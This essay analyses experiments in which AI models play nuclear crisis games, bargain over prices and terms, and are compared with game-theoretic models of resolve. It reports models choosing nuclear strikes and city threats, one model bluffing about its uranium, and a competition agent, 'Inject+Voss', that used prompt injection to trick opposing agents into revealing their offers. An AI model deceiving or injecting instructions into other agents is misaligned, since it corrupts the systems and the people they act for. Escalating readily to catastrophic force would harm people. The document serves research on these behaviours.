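Nuclear fighting weakened the winner too. If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces that turn, and in an all-out exchange each lost 70%. But these losses did not count towards the result, and mattered only if the game lasted long enough for the weakened forces to affect later turns.

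In Claude's game against itself, for example, one copy was 3.95 behind and close to defeat on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened to destroy cities (850), while the other copy threatened only military forces (350). This gap of 500 reversed the game, and the copy that had been losing won with a lead of 5.0.

Another rule favoured actual nuclear use. Until one side had carried out a tactical nuclear strike, a threat against cities counted as 350 instead of 850. If the opponent was also at 350, such a threat gained no territory before the first strike but a great deal after it. Payne found that nuclear threats had to be backed by action to be effective, but this finding was partly a result of the game's rules.

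Accidents did not create much shared danger. In Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," both sides fear an accident because it would hurt them both. In Payne's game, an accident escalated one side's action, and that side could still win. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war through accidents, and both games counted as victories.

The game is therefore quite different from Chicken. A model could escalate a long way with almost no risk of a result that the scoring treated as a disaster, so the game itself rewarded risk-taking. GPT-5.2 lost when it held back and won when it escalated, which is close to what the rules alone would produce. This doesn't show that the same policy would succeed if nuclear war ruined both sides.

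The rules also help to explain why no model conceded. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A concession could only give territory away, because a side could get nothing in return. The absence of concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming, would be more alarming in a game where a side could save something by conceding.

The game GPT-5.2 played against itself may have had the best result of the tournament, because a real government would probably prefer it to any of the victories. It was the only game of the 21 that never reached the level of a nuclear strike. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after all 40 turns one side was 0.48 ahead.

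This criticism weakens Payne's findings about dispositions less than the findings about who wins. The models did not have the numbers behind their options, and the scenarios cast them as leaders of nuclear-armed nations. GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" even as it chose a tactical strike. Claude was willing to threaten cities in most of its games, and Gemini threatened to attack population centres. If the models took the scenario at face value, they were accepting serious risks, regardless of how the games were scored.

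Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by contrast, describes AI crisis simulations in which decisive victories were rare and the usual results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

### What the deadlines changed

The sample is very small. GPT-5.2's 0% win rate in open-ended games comes from four games, three of them against Claude. A player with an even chance in each game would lose all four one time in sixteen. The reversal against Claude is more striking, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games. But if its three wins were distributed at random among those six games, all three would be in deadline games one time in twenty.

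Payne also did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline in the main tournament. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline scenarios were about national survival. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that all options must be considered. A model might escalate after reading this even with unlimited time. Payne acknowledges the problem but notes that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even in the first-strike scenario. This suggests that the deadline mattered, though Payne gives no figures for those rounds.

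A deadline could change GPT-5.2's behaviour without changing its underlying attitude to risk. The baseline agent from the threshold formula (10 for winning, 4 for yielding, −20 for disaster) has a threshold of 20%. An agent that yields in an open-ended game has time to recover the lost ground, but yielding on the last turn means losing for good. If this lowers the value of yielding to −10, the threshold rises to 20/30, or 67%. GPT-5.2 closely followed this logic on the final turn of a contest over mining rights, writing that there was no future turn in which to recover and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat.

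Payne offers a different explanation, that OpenAI's training gave the model a preference for restraint that only strong pressure could overcome. The suspected cause is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer, and raters may well prefer diplomatic ones. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The two explanations are compatible, since training could have changed how bad disaster or yielding looked to the model, and the deadline could then have changed its choice.

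Skill is hard to separate from disposition in these simulations, because changing the model changes both. Claude's predictions missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, but it was not much worse than Claude at predicting its opponents, so disposition may have mattered more than skill in its defeats in open-ended crises.

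### How stable is a model's restraint?

Payne's tournament rests on the assumption that one game between two models reveals lasting tendencies in them. There is some evidence for this, since Payne and Alloui-Cros had seen similar contrasts between earlier models from the same companies in 2025. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark gives reason to doubt it. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions.

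The models still differed on average, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu). Gemini chose both no escalation (58% of answers) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

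These rates are much lower than Payne's, but they are per decision, whereas Payne's is the share of games (95%) that reached the level of a nuclear strike. A model that rarely chooses nuclear weapons can still use them in nearly every long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of reaching that level, 96% of games would include at least one that did.

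Restraint can also depend on the language of the prompt. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied how well the state was doing and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. These are some of the launch rates in English and Japanese:

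| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning comfortably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a state that was winning comfortably. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so some of the difference between languages could come from the translation, but the 93% and 37% runs used the same English prompt.

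Launching carried no risk of retaliation in this experiment, so the experiment did not measure resolve. An agent that cared only about winning would launch every time. The models that held back must have cared about something the prompt left out, and their reasoning often mentioned civilians or morality. When Claude Sonnet was winning comfortably and reasoned in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. An agent can therefore yield because it objects to the means of winning, even if it would tolerate a lot of risk. Someone looking only at who backed down would mistake this for low resolve.

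GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario, so a general objection to them is unlikely to explain its restraint in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent's scenario had no further rounds and an opponent that could not retaliate, and either difference could explain the change. A model that is peaceful when its opponent is dangerous and the game has no deadline may behave very differently when the opponent cannot retaliate and the game is about to end.

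### When conceding earns something

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models that Payne tested, and Payne thought their successors might behave differently. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fifteen models played 54 matches in which each side mined resources, built units and tried to destroy the other's base. A side could win with tanks, with a nuclear launch or by getting the other side to accept an ultimatum. Neither side could see how much uranium the other had.

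Nuclear launches decided 46 of the matches, and in every one of them only the winner launched. As Ricci explains, this pattern is largely a product of the rules. Launches were secret and took effect at the end of the turn, so the loser got no warning and could have answered only by happening to launch in the same turn. The result therefore shows little about whether the losers lacked resolve, though it does show that none of them launched early on the mere suspicion that its opponent was about to.

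Unlike Payne's game, this one gave a losing side some reason to settle, though a weak one. A win was worth 3 points, an agreed peace 1, accepting an ultimatum 0.5, and defeat or mutual destruction 0. By the threshold formula, a model should accept an ultimatum only if it thinks its chance of losing is above (3 − 0.5)/3, or 83%, and peace only if that chance is above (3 − 1)/3, or 67%. Models accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums and 1 of 14 peace proposals. With these payoffs, refusing most offers was quite sensible.

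The single peace agreement in Ricci's matches is the clearest case there of a threat that worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units of uranium but told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 needed for a bomb, and demanded that GLM accept a draw. GLM, which had only 11, treated the threat as real and agreed. Here the weaker side yielded because it was behind, as expected if capability decides outcomes. The bluff hardly mattered, because DeepSeek was probably one turn away from being able to launch. That also means the threat may have been a mistake, because DeepSeek got 1 point from the draw and might have got 3 by waiting.

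### Pressure between unequal allies

In most contests between unequal parties, no party can destroy another. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds.

Their simplest model of the dispute has two players and favours the stronger one. If the United States applies pressure, it gets 3 when Denmark accepts and 0 when Denmark resists. If it offers a partnership, it gets 2 when Denmark accepts and −1 when Denmark resists. Pressure is therefore better for the United States whatever Denmark does. Denmark gets 1 by accepting pressure and 0 by resisting it, so it should give in. The game differs from Chicken because the United States has no reason to back down even if it expects Denmark to resist.

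The AI models were less confrontational than this, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their behavior. Under the basic prompt, 10.7% of actions were escalatory, a category that covers military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave the alliance. This rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the takeover prompt, though the increase ranged from barely any for Claude Opus 4.7 to the largest for Kimi K2.6.

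These figures need some caution. Adl and Williams could identify only 2,185 of the archive's 3,615 games as real runs of the AI models, and most of the others appear to come from a program that stood in for the models. Their main results use the English games, which include all the real runs, but about 15% of those games still seem to be ones they classed as simulated or uncertain. The effect of the coercion prompt is large enough that it would probably remain if those games were removed.

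The United States obtained concessions without using any pressure in only 1.9% of the games classed as clean, and only three of the eight models ever did so. This figure excludes anything it gained by pressure, so it doesn't show whether the United States, as the stronger ally, would have done better by threatening.

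## AI agents bargaining over prices and terms

When talks over a price fail, each side usually loses only the deal, so experiments on this kind of bargaining can't show who would yield in the face of disaster. But they can separate what an agent gains from skill, from leverage and from *toughness* (how hard it pushes for its own terms), which Payne's simulated crises mixed together. To do this, researchers can assign models at random, or keep the model and change its instructions.

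### What a better model is worth

The cleanest test of skill took place in December 2025, when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone.

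Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Because Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, people with Opus and people with Haiku should have had similar goods, budgets and alternatives, so differences in their results mostly reflect the agents' skill.

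People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. If the two effects add up, as they do in the statistical model, an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

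People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A survey this small could easily miss a modest preference for Opus. But these people had seen the results from all four markets before they answered, while a seller outside an experiment whose agent got $38 for a bike would have no other result to compare it with.

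Liang and Xu also found that a better model takes a larger share of the gains, at least when both models come from the same company. They paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in negotiations over a supply contract. The table shows the buyer's share.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Deals took an average of 2.46 rounds when GPT-5.2 was selling and 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was. Each extra round reduced the value of the deal, so GPT-5.2's higher profit may partly reflect a greater willingness to wait, not just greater bargaining skill.

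When models from different companies bargained, a model's capability poorly predicted its share of the gains. Qwen3-Max was about as good as GPT-5.2 at creating gains when each bargained with a copy of itself. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91% of the gains against its own copy and 61% against Gemini 3 Pro. But when it sold to Gemini, Gemini took 79%. Its readiness to concede as a seller looks more like a disposition than a lack of skill. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold for agents from different companies.

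### Toughness and warmth

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran an international competition at MIT in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, they haggled over a used table. The final had 197 agents, and every pair negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations, about 116,000 of them in the final.

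GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness about the agent's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

Dominant agents claimed somewhat more in some of the negotiations. When agents agreed on a price for the chair, a prompt rated 60 points more dominant brought in about $5 more, compared with an average of roughly $41. Dominance also helped a little with the job contract but made no clear difference with the table or the rental contract. Warm agents closed more deals in all four negotiations. They got less out of each deal in three of them, but still earned more overall in all four negotiations.

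Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to drive talks into an impasse. The regressions suggest that the cause was coldness rather than dominance, which had no significant effect on the rate of agreement in any of the four negotiations. Two of the agents in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) fit this reading. "The Art of the Deal" was told to be ruthless and ignore fairness, and it struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport as a therapist would, then use whatever it learned to get as much as possible. It was good at both reaching deals and claiming value.

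Many entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson. The 157 who took part in both rounds received feedback on their first agents before writing their second, and on average they made their prompts less warm and more dominant.

Entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was also weak. In Liang and Xu's experiments, it accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 36% of its negotiations. Tactics that work between copies of it may fail against a better model.

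### A larger share of fewer deals

In the rental negotiation, better deals can fail to make up for more frequent breakdowns. An agent got 500 points if talks failed and could get up to 3,500 if they succeeded. The table gives approximate figures, calculated from the regression results of Vaccaro and colleagues, for a cold prompt (warmth 20) and a warm one (warmth 80), both with a dominance of 50.

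| | Cold prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that end in a deal | 53% | 68% |
| Points from each deal | 2,815 | 2,708 |
| Points if talks fail | 500 | 500 |
| Average over all talks | 1,727 | 2,001 |

A deal left the cold agent 2,315 points better off than no deal, about 5% more than the warm agent's 2,208. That larger gain could make up for losing about one in twenty of the deals that the warm agent would have made, but the cold agent lost more than one in five.

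In Project Deal, Opus closed more deals than Haiku and also got better prices. Skill can improve both at once, whereas cold agents got slightly better terms but failed to reach a deal much more often.

### Do agents use their leverage?

In the house negotiations run by Shah and colleagues, two of the four small models ignored leverage and another, o4-mini, got it backwards. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt included details of the local market:

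| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Stronger sellers should get higher prices, and stronger buyers should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed either pattern, and only for buyers. With o4-mini, a seller in no hurry settled for $226,300, while a desperate one got $235,000. As a buyer, o4-mini also made its sharpest concessions when it was strong.

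The prompts may be partly responsible. The strong seller's prompt described high demand and no urgency, while the weak seller's described a recession and a wish to sell "come what may". Neither prompt gave a value for the seller's alternative, and each side's price limit stayed the same whether that side was strong or weak. An agent that followed Zeuthen's rule and treated its price limit as the value of failure would have settled at the same price in every version, so it isn't obviously a mistake to ignore the described circumstances and use the numbers.

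Agents did respond when the prompt expressed leverage as a number. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each would lose with every round of delay. As in Abreu and Gul's model, losing less by waiting is an advantage. Buyers kept 70.9% of the gains when they lost 10% a round and sellers lost 60%, and 40.2% when these rates were reversed. Theory predicted a much wider gap, with buyers keeping about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second.

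The cost of delay accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, and model tier for only 8%. The 90% figure is high partly because the costs varied widely. Still, the cost of delay affected the split even in the weakest tier, which included GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the wording of the house prompts was a problem, not just the age of the models.

A firm might therefore gain by making its agent more patient than the firm itself is. Liang and Xu find that the best level of patience depends on the model and its role. But in their experiment, the other agent's prompt told it how patient its opponent was, and it had no reason to doubt this. In a real negotiation, a retailer could claim to be in no hurry whether or not that was true.

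### Knowing what the other side wants

In a study by Cosentino and colleagues, AI agents understood their opponents but gained little from it. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, such as price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Scores ran from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal.

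| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better. The seller did slightly worse, which could be chance, but it clearly did not benefit from having the list.

Sellers used the lists mainly to move their offers towards what the buyer wanted, and got little in return. Buyers were more likely to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted for it, but this did not bring the deals closer to an efficient outcome.

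The same weakness could matter in a dangerous contest. An agent might correctly judge that its opponent is more afraid of disaster, but then reassure the opponent when it could have held out.

### When failure costs more than a deal

The same behaviour can be sensible in price bargaining and reckless elsewhere. Suppose the seller of a chair would gain $40 at its own price, $20 at the buyer's price and nothing if the sale fell through. By the threshold formula, the seller should hold out as long as the risk of losing the sale is below 20/40, or 50%. If failure cost the seller $400, the threshold would be 20/440, or about 4.5%. Holding out at a 30% risk is sensible in the first case and reckless in the second, and an agent's record when failure costs nothing can't show whether it would concede when failure costs $400.

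Between 25% and 37% of talks in the MIT competition failed, depending on the negotiation. That failure rate is tolerable when everyone has an alternative, such as another chair or another tenant. If each side had lost 2,000 points whenever the rental negotiation failed, and the agents had behaved the same way, the cold agent would have averaged 552 points and the warm one 1,201. The cold agent could then have lost only about one in 45 of the warm agent's deals without averaging fewer points than the warm agent.

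But the agents probably would have behaved differently, because their opponents would also have been more afraid of failure. Cold agents did badly in the competition because others could walk away from them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. When failure is a disaster, each breakdown hurts a tough agent more. But its opponents may also tolerate more before they let talks break down, and price bargaining can't show which effect is larger.

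Some kinds of skill may also matter less. The better models in these studies found good trades and avoided contracts that lost money. Once the packaging agents have agreed on everything except the last $100,000, there are no more trades to find. The remaining dispute is close to the game of Chicken, in which models from the same family have behaved very differently.

### Why sounding tough says little about resolve

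Some people in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively. These agents sold items for about $6 more, but their owners had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gain was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between Opus and Haiku because participants chose their own instructions, and it does not rule out a small effect.

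The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept up the act throughout. A harsher tone probably had little effect because it did not change the owners' limits. An agent that will accept $30 for a lamp will still accept $30 after a few rude messages. Its opponent can also dismiss the rudeness because it commits the agent to nothing.

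Instructions can greatly affect an agent's results when they change what it does. In the MIT competition, where every agent used the same model, average earnings in the chair negotiation ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. The prompt that won overall made its agent work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions for another AI system in the text that system reads. According to MIT Sloan, it asked opponents to list their offers from opening to final and assured them that it would not see the answers. Preparation and trickery made agents more effective without requiring them to accept more risk.

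A better test of resolve would penalize the agents if talks fail and tell both how likely talks are to collapse in each further round. Researchers could randomly instruct some agents to yield once the total risk of collapse reached 5% and others at 20%, then tell half of each group to be polite and half to be harsh. If the agents with the higher limit won more often whatever their tone, actual resolve would be deciding the outcome. If the harsh agents won more often whatever their limit, their opponents would be reacting to displayed resolve. The researchers would also need to check when each agent yielded, because a model told to yield at 20% might do so at 10%.

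## When evolution favours reckless players

A researcher can instruct one AI agent to accept more risk than another. In animals, natural selection shapes this behaviour, because those that do well in contests leave more offspring, and whatever made them hold out or give way becomes more common. Biologists have modelled contests this way since the 1970s, and economists apply similar models to people and firms that copy whatever works for their rivals.

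One argument holds that this kind of selection breeds recklessness:

1. Opponents can see that a player is reckless.
2. When they see it, they yield.
3. The player gains more from their yielding than it loses in disasters.
4. Others copy the players that score highest.

Each premise holds in some models and fails in others.

### Whether fighting pays for itself

Fights between animals of the same species rarely cause serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as having evolved for the good of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that restraint also benefits the individual animal.

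The simplest game of this kind is Hawk–Dove, the biologists' version of Chicken. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent fights. Suppose the prize adds 4 to an animal's payoff, an injury subtracts 10, and the animals are evenly matched. The table shows the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
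| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. Two Doves each win half the time.

A lone Hawk among Doves does very well, but Hawks do worse as they become more common because they meet each other more often. If a share *h* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff is 4 − 7*h* and a Dove's is 2 − 2*h*. These are equal when *h* is 0.4. Hawks spread when their share is below this level and decline when it is above, so the share is stable at 40%. In general, the stable share is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, as long as the harm is greater than the value.

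The main objection to the premise that recklessness gains more than it loses is that this holds only at first, because the gains shrink as others copy it. At the stable share of 40% Hawks, Hawks and Doves both average 1.2, although everyone would get 2 in a population of Doves. Fighting does as well as yielding at that point, so it is reckless only above 40%, where selection reduces the share of Hawks.

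The limit disappears if others bear enough of the harm from fighters' injuries. Suppose they bear 60% of it, so that an injury of 10 takes only 4 from the Hawk. Two Hawks then average 0, which is what a Dove gets against a Hawk, and a Hawk still does better than a Dove against Doves, so everyone ends up fighting. Each fight produces a prize of 4 and an injury of 10, and the net loss of 6 falls entirely on outsiders. If the outsider is the fighter's own principal, fighting is sensible given the fighter's stakes but reckless given the principal's.

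Animals can also stop partway through a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed a "graduated risk" game in which each contestant decides in advance how far it will escalate, and therefore how much risk of injury it will accept. This is its resolve. If everyone had the same resolve, a different level would do better, so the stable population contains a wide range. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, their formula implies that the most cautious tenth would accept a risk of less than 7%, and the boldest tenth more than 47%. (Nobody can risk more than 50%, because only one of the two gets hurt.)

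The average is 4/(4 + 10), or about 29%. The threshold formula gives the same figure for a player that gets nothing by yielding. Doubling the injury penalty lowers the average to 17%. Selection in this model therefore keeps average resolve in line with the stakes but leaves some players much bolder than others.

### When one side is stronger

Maynard Smith and Parker also considered unequal contests. Suppose the stronger side wins a fight with probability *x*, only the loser pays the injury cost, and both sides know which is stronger. Against an opponent that will not back down, fighting earns:

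- 4*x* − 10(1 − *x*) for the stronger side;
- 4(1 − *x*) − 10*x* for the weaker side.

The weaker side's payoff from a fight is always negative, so it does best to yield to a stronger opponent that is sure to fight. So one stable arrangement is for the strong to fight and the weak to yield.

The reverse can also be stable. If the weak always fight, the strong do better to yield as long as 4*x* − 10(1 − *x*) is negative, which means *x* is below 10/14, or about 0.71. With *x* at 0.6, a strong animal would average −1.6 by fighting and 0 by yielding. With *x* at 0.8, it would average 1.2 by fighting, so it would do better to fight. In general, this equilibrium is stable while *x* is below C/(V + C), where V is the prize and C the cost of injury, and above that point capability decides the contest.

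Even below 0.71, a population seems unlikely to come to let the weak win. Suppose that 40% of animals fight regardless of their strength and that *x* is 0.6. Yielding averages 1.2 for any animal, while fighting averages 1.76 for a strong one and 0.64 for a weak one. Fighting when strong and yielding when weak will therefore spread. Maynard Smith and Parker proved a similar result for contests in which one side values the prize more. A population that starts by ignoring this difference moves towards letting the side with more to gain win.

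If the weak do come to win by convention, a worse injury makes the convention harder to overturn. With an injury cost of 100, the strong would have to win at least 96% of fights to gain by challenging it. If every fight injured both sides, as a crash does in Chicken, a strong animal would get 4*x* − 10 by fighting, which is negative even if it always wins. A higher chance of winning then cannot overturn the convention, though strength could still help by making the injury less severe. This gives some support to the view that capability matters less when disaster would ruin both sides.

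Mistakes about strength cause fights, because two animals may each believe they are stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker studied contestants that misjudge their relative size a third of the time. If the larger animal wins every fight, a population in which larger animals give way to smaller ones cannot be stable. If the larger animal wins only two-thirds of fights, such a population can be stable when the harm from an injury is between 2.3 and 18 times the value of the prize.

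A contest can also reveal who is stronger. In another example, the prize is worth 10 and successive lost rounds reduce a player's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The stable policy is to quit after losing one round if the stronger side wins 95% of rounds, and after losing three if it wins 70%. When the players are equally strong, they learn nothing from the result of a round, and 72% stay in until they have lost four.

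### Opponents who refuse to yield

An animal that always yields may end up with nothing to lose. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) applied this idea to the convention that an intruder yields to the owner of a territory. In a population that respects ownership, owners keep their territories for a long time. If animals need a territory to breed and vacant territories are rare, an intruder that always retreats will probably never have offspring. Dying in a fight is then hardly worse than walking away, so the intruder fights even if it will probably lose. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect".

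The threshold formula gives the same result. Suppose owning a territory is worth 10 and death is worth 0. An intruder that can expect 6 from waiting for a vacancy has a threshold of 4/10, or 40%. If it can expect only 0.5, its threshold is 9.5/10, or 95%. The desperado's stakes justify the risk, so it isn't reckless, but it looks just like a reckless player to an owner that expects it to retreat.

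The effect depends on whether the same individuals always lose. Grafen calls an asymmetry "divisive" if respecting it would mean that some individuals lose for the rest of their lives. Adult size is divisive because a small adult stays small, but a rule that favours the old is not, because a young animal can expect its turn and so has a reason to stay alive. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight that soon disappear, so an intruder that retreats loses little, and respect for ownership can persist.

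If reckless players win everything that matters, the players that yield to them will have less and less to protect, and so less reason to keep yielding. This is a serious problem for the premise that opponents yield. A reckless player does better if its opponents can still gain something of value elsewhere.

The effect can be hard to see in records of past contests. Grafen points out that an intruder may visit many territories to see whether they are vacant or how strong the owners are, and then fight seriously only for the most weakly defended one. An observer would see many owners apparently winning by convention and perhaps one real fight, and would therefore overestimate how reliably intruders yield.

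Opponents may also fight back without being desperate. Maynard Smith and Price found that one stable strategy is to display at first but fight if the opponent does. With the payoffs above, these "retaliators" average 2 against each other, while a Hawk averages −3 against them. Doves do as well as retaliators in such a population and could slowly accumulate by chance, but Hawks could not spread until Doves made up about 71% of the population.

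Retaliation is one stable outcome with these strategies. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves later found another, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack first but run away if the opponent fights back. Two species with the same weapons and prizes could therefore evolve very different ways of fighting, depending on how their ancestors behaved.

### Whether opponents can tell

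An ordinary Hawk gains nothing from being recognised, because the other animals in the basic game do not adjust to it. Models of the *evolution of preferences* add this adjustment. Players choose their actions based on what they want and how they expect the opponent to respond, and selection acts on those preferences. A player can then want something other than its real payoff, such as winning for its own sake, and selection determines whether that preference spreads.

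Evolution often favours reckless players if their opponents can see that they are reckless. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game with continuous choices, a player whose preferences are visible benefits from some degree of almost any kind of distortion in those preferences away from its actual payoffs. A small distortion moves the player only slightly away from its best action, so the direct loss is negligible, while the effect on the opponent's behaviour is generally larger. The useful distortion may be towards boldness or caution, depending on the game.

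One of their examples can be read as two players deciding how hard to push for a shared market. If they push by *x* and *y*, the first earns (28 − 0.8*y* − *x*)*x*, and the second earns the same with *x* and *y* reversed. (The numbers 28 and 0.8 are chosen here for illustration.) Two unbiased players each push by 10 and earn 100. Now suppose the first overestimates the return on each unit of its own effort by 1.68. The results are:

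| | First player pushes | Second player pushes | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is biased | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| First is biased, second does not notice | 11 | 10 | 99 | 92 |
| First is biased, second sees it | 11 | 9.6 | 102.5 | 92.2 |

The bias lowers the first player's payoff by 1 if nobody notices it, but raises it by 2.5 if the opponent sees the bias and backs off.

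This advantage disappears when everyone is biased. Heifetz and colleagues show that selection in this game leads both players to the same positive bias. With the numbers above, each would push by about 11.3 and earn about 87. Selection makes both players bolder but leaves them worse off, because boldness helps a player by making the other retreat, and here neither retreats.

Heifetz and colleagues also point out that a player can benefit from hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. A player that understood this might choose a delegate bolder than itself.

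If preferences are completely hidden, a distortion only lowers the player's real payoff. Heifetz and colleagues note that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, among others, have shown that maximising one's real payoff is evolutionarily stable in this case. In most real cases, preferences are partly visible. In the market example, distortions survive even when players see each other's preferences with some error.

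Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some otherwise stable outcomes can break down if players receive, even very rarely, a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. These outcomes are strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by changing only its own strategy. In reply, Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that all strict equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. A rare but reliable look at an opponent's instructions could therefore affect selection more than frequent vague hints.

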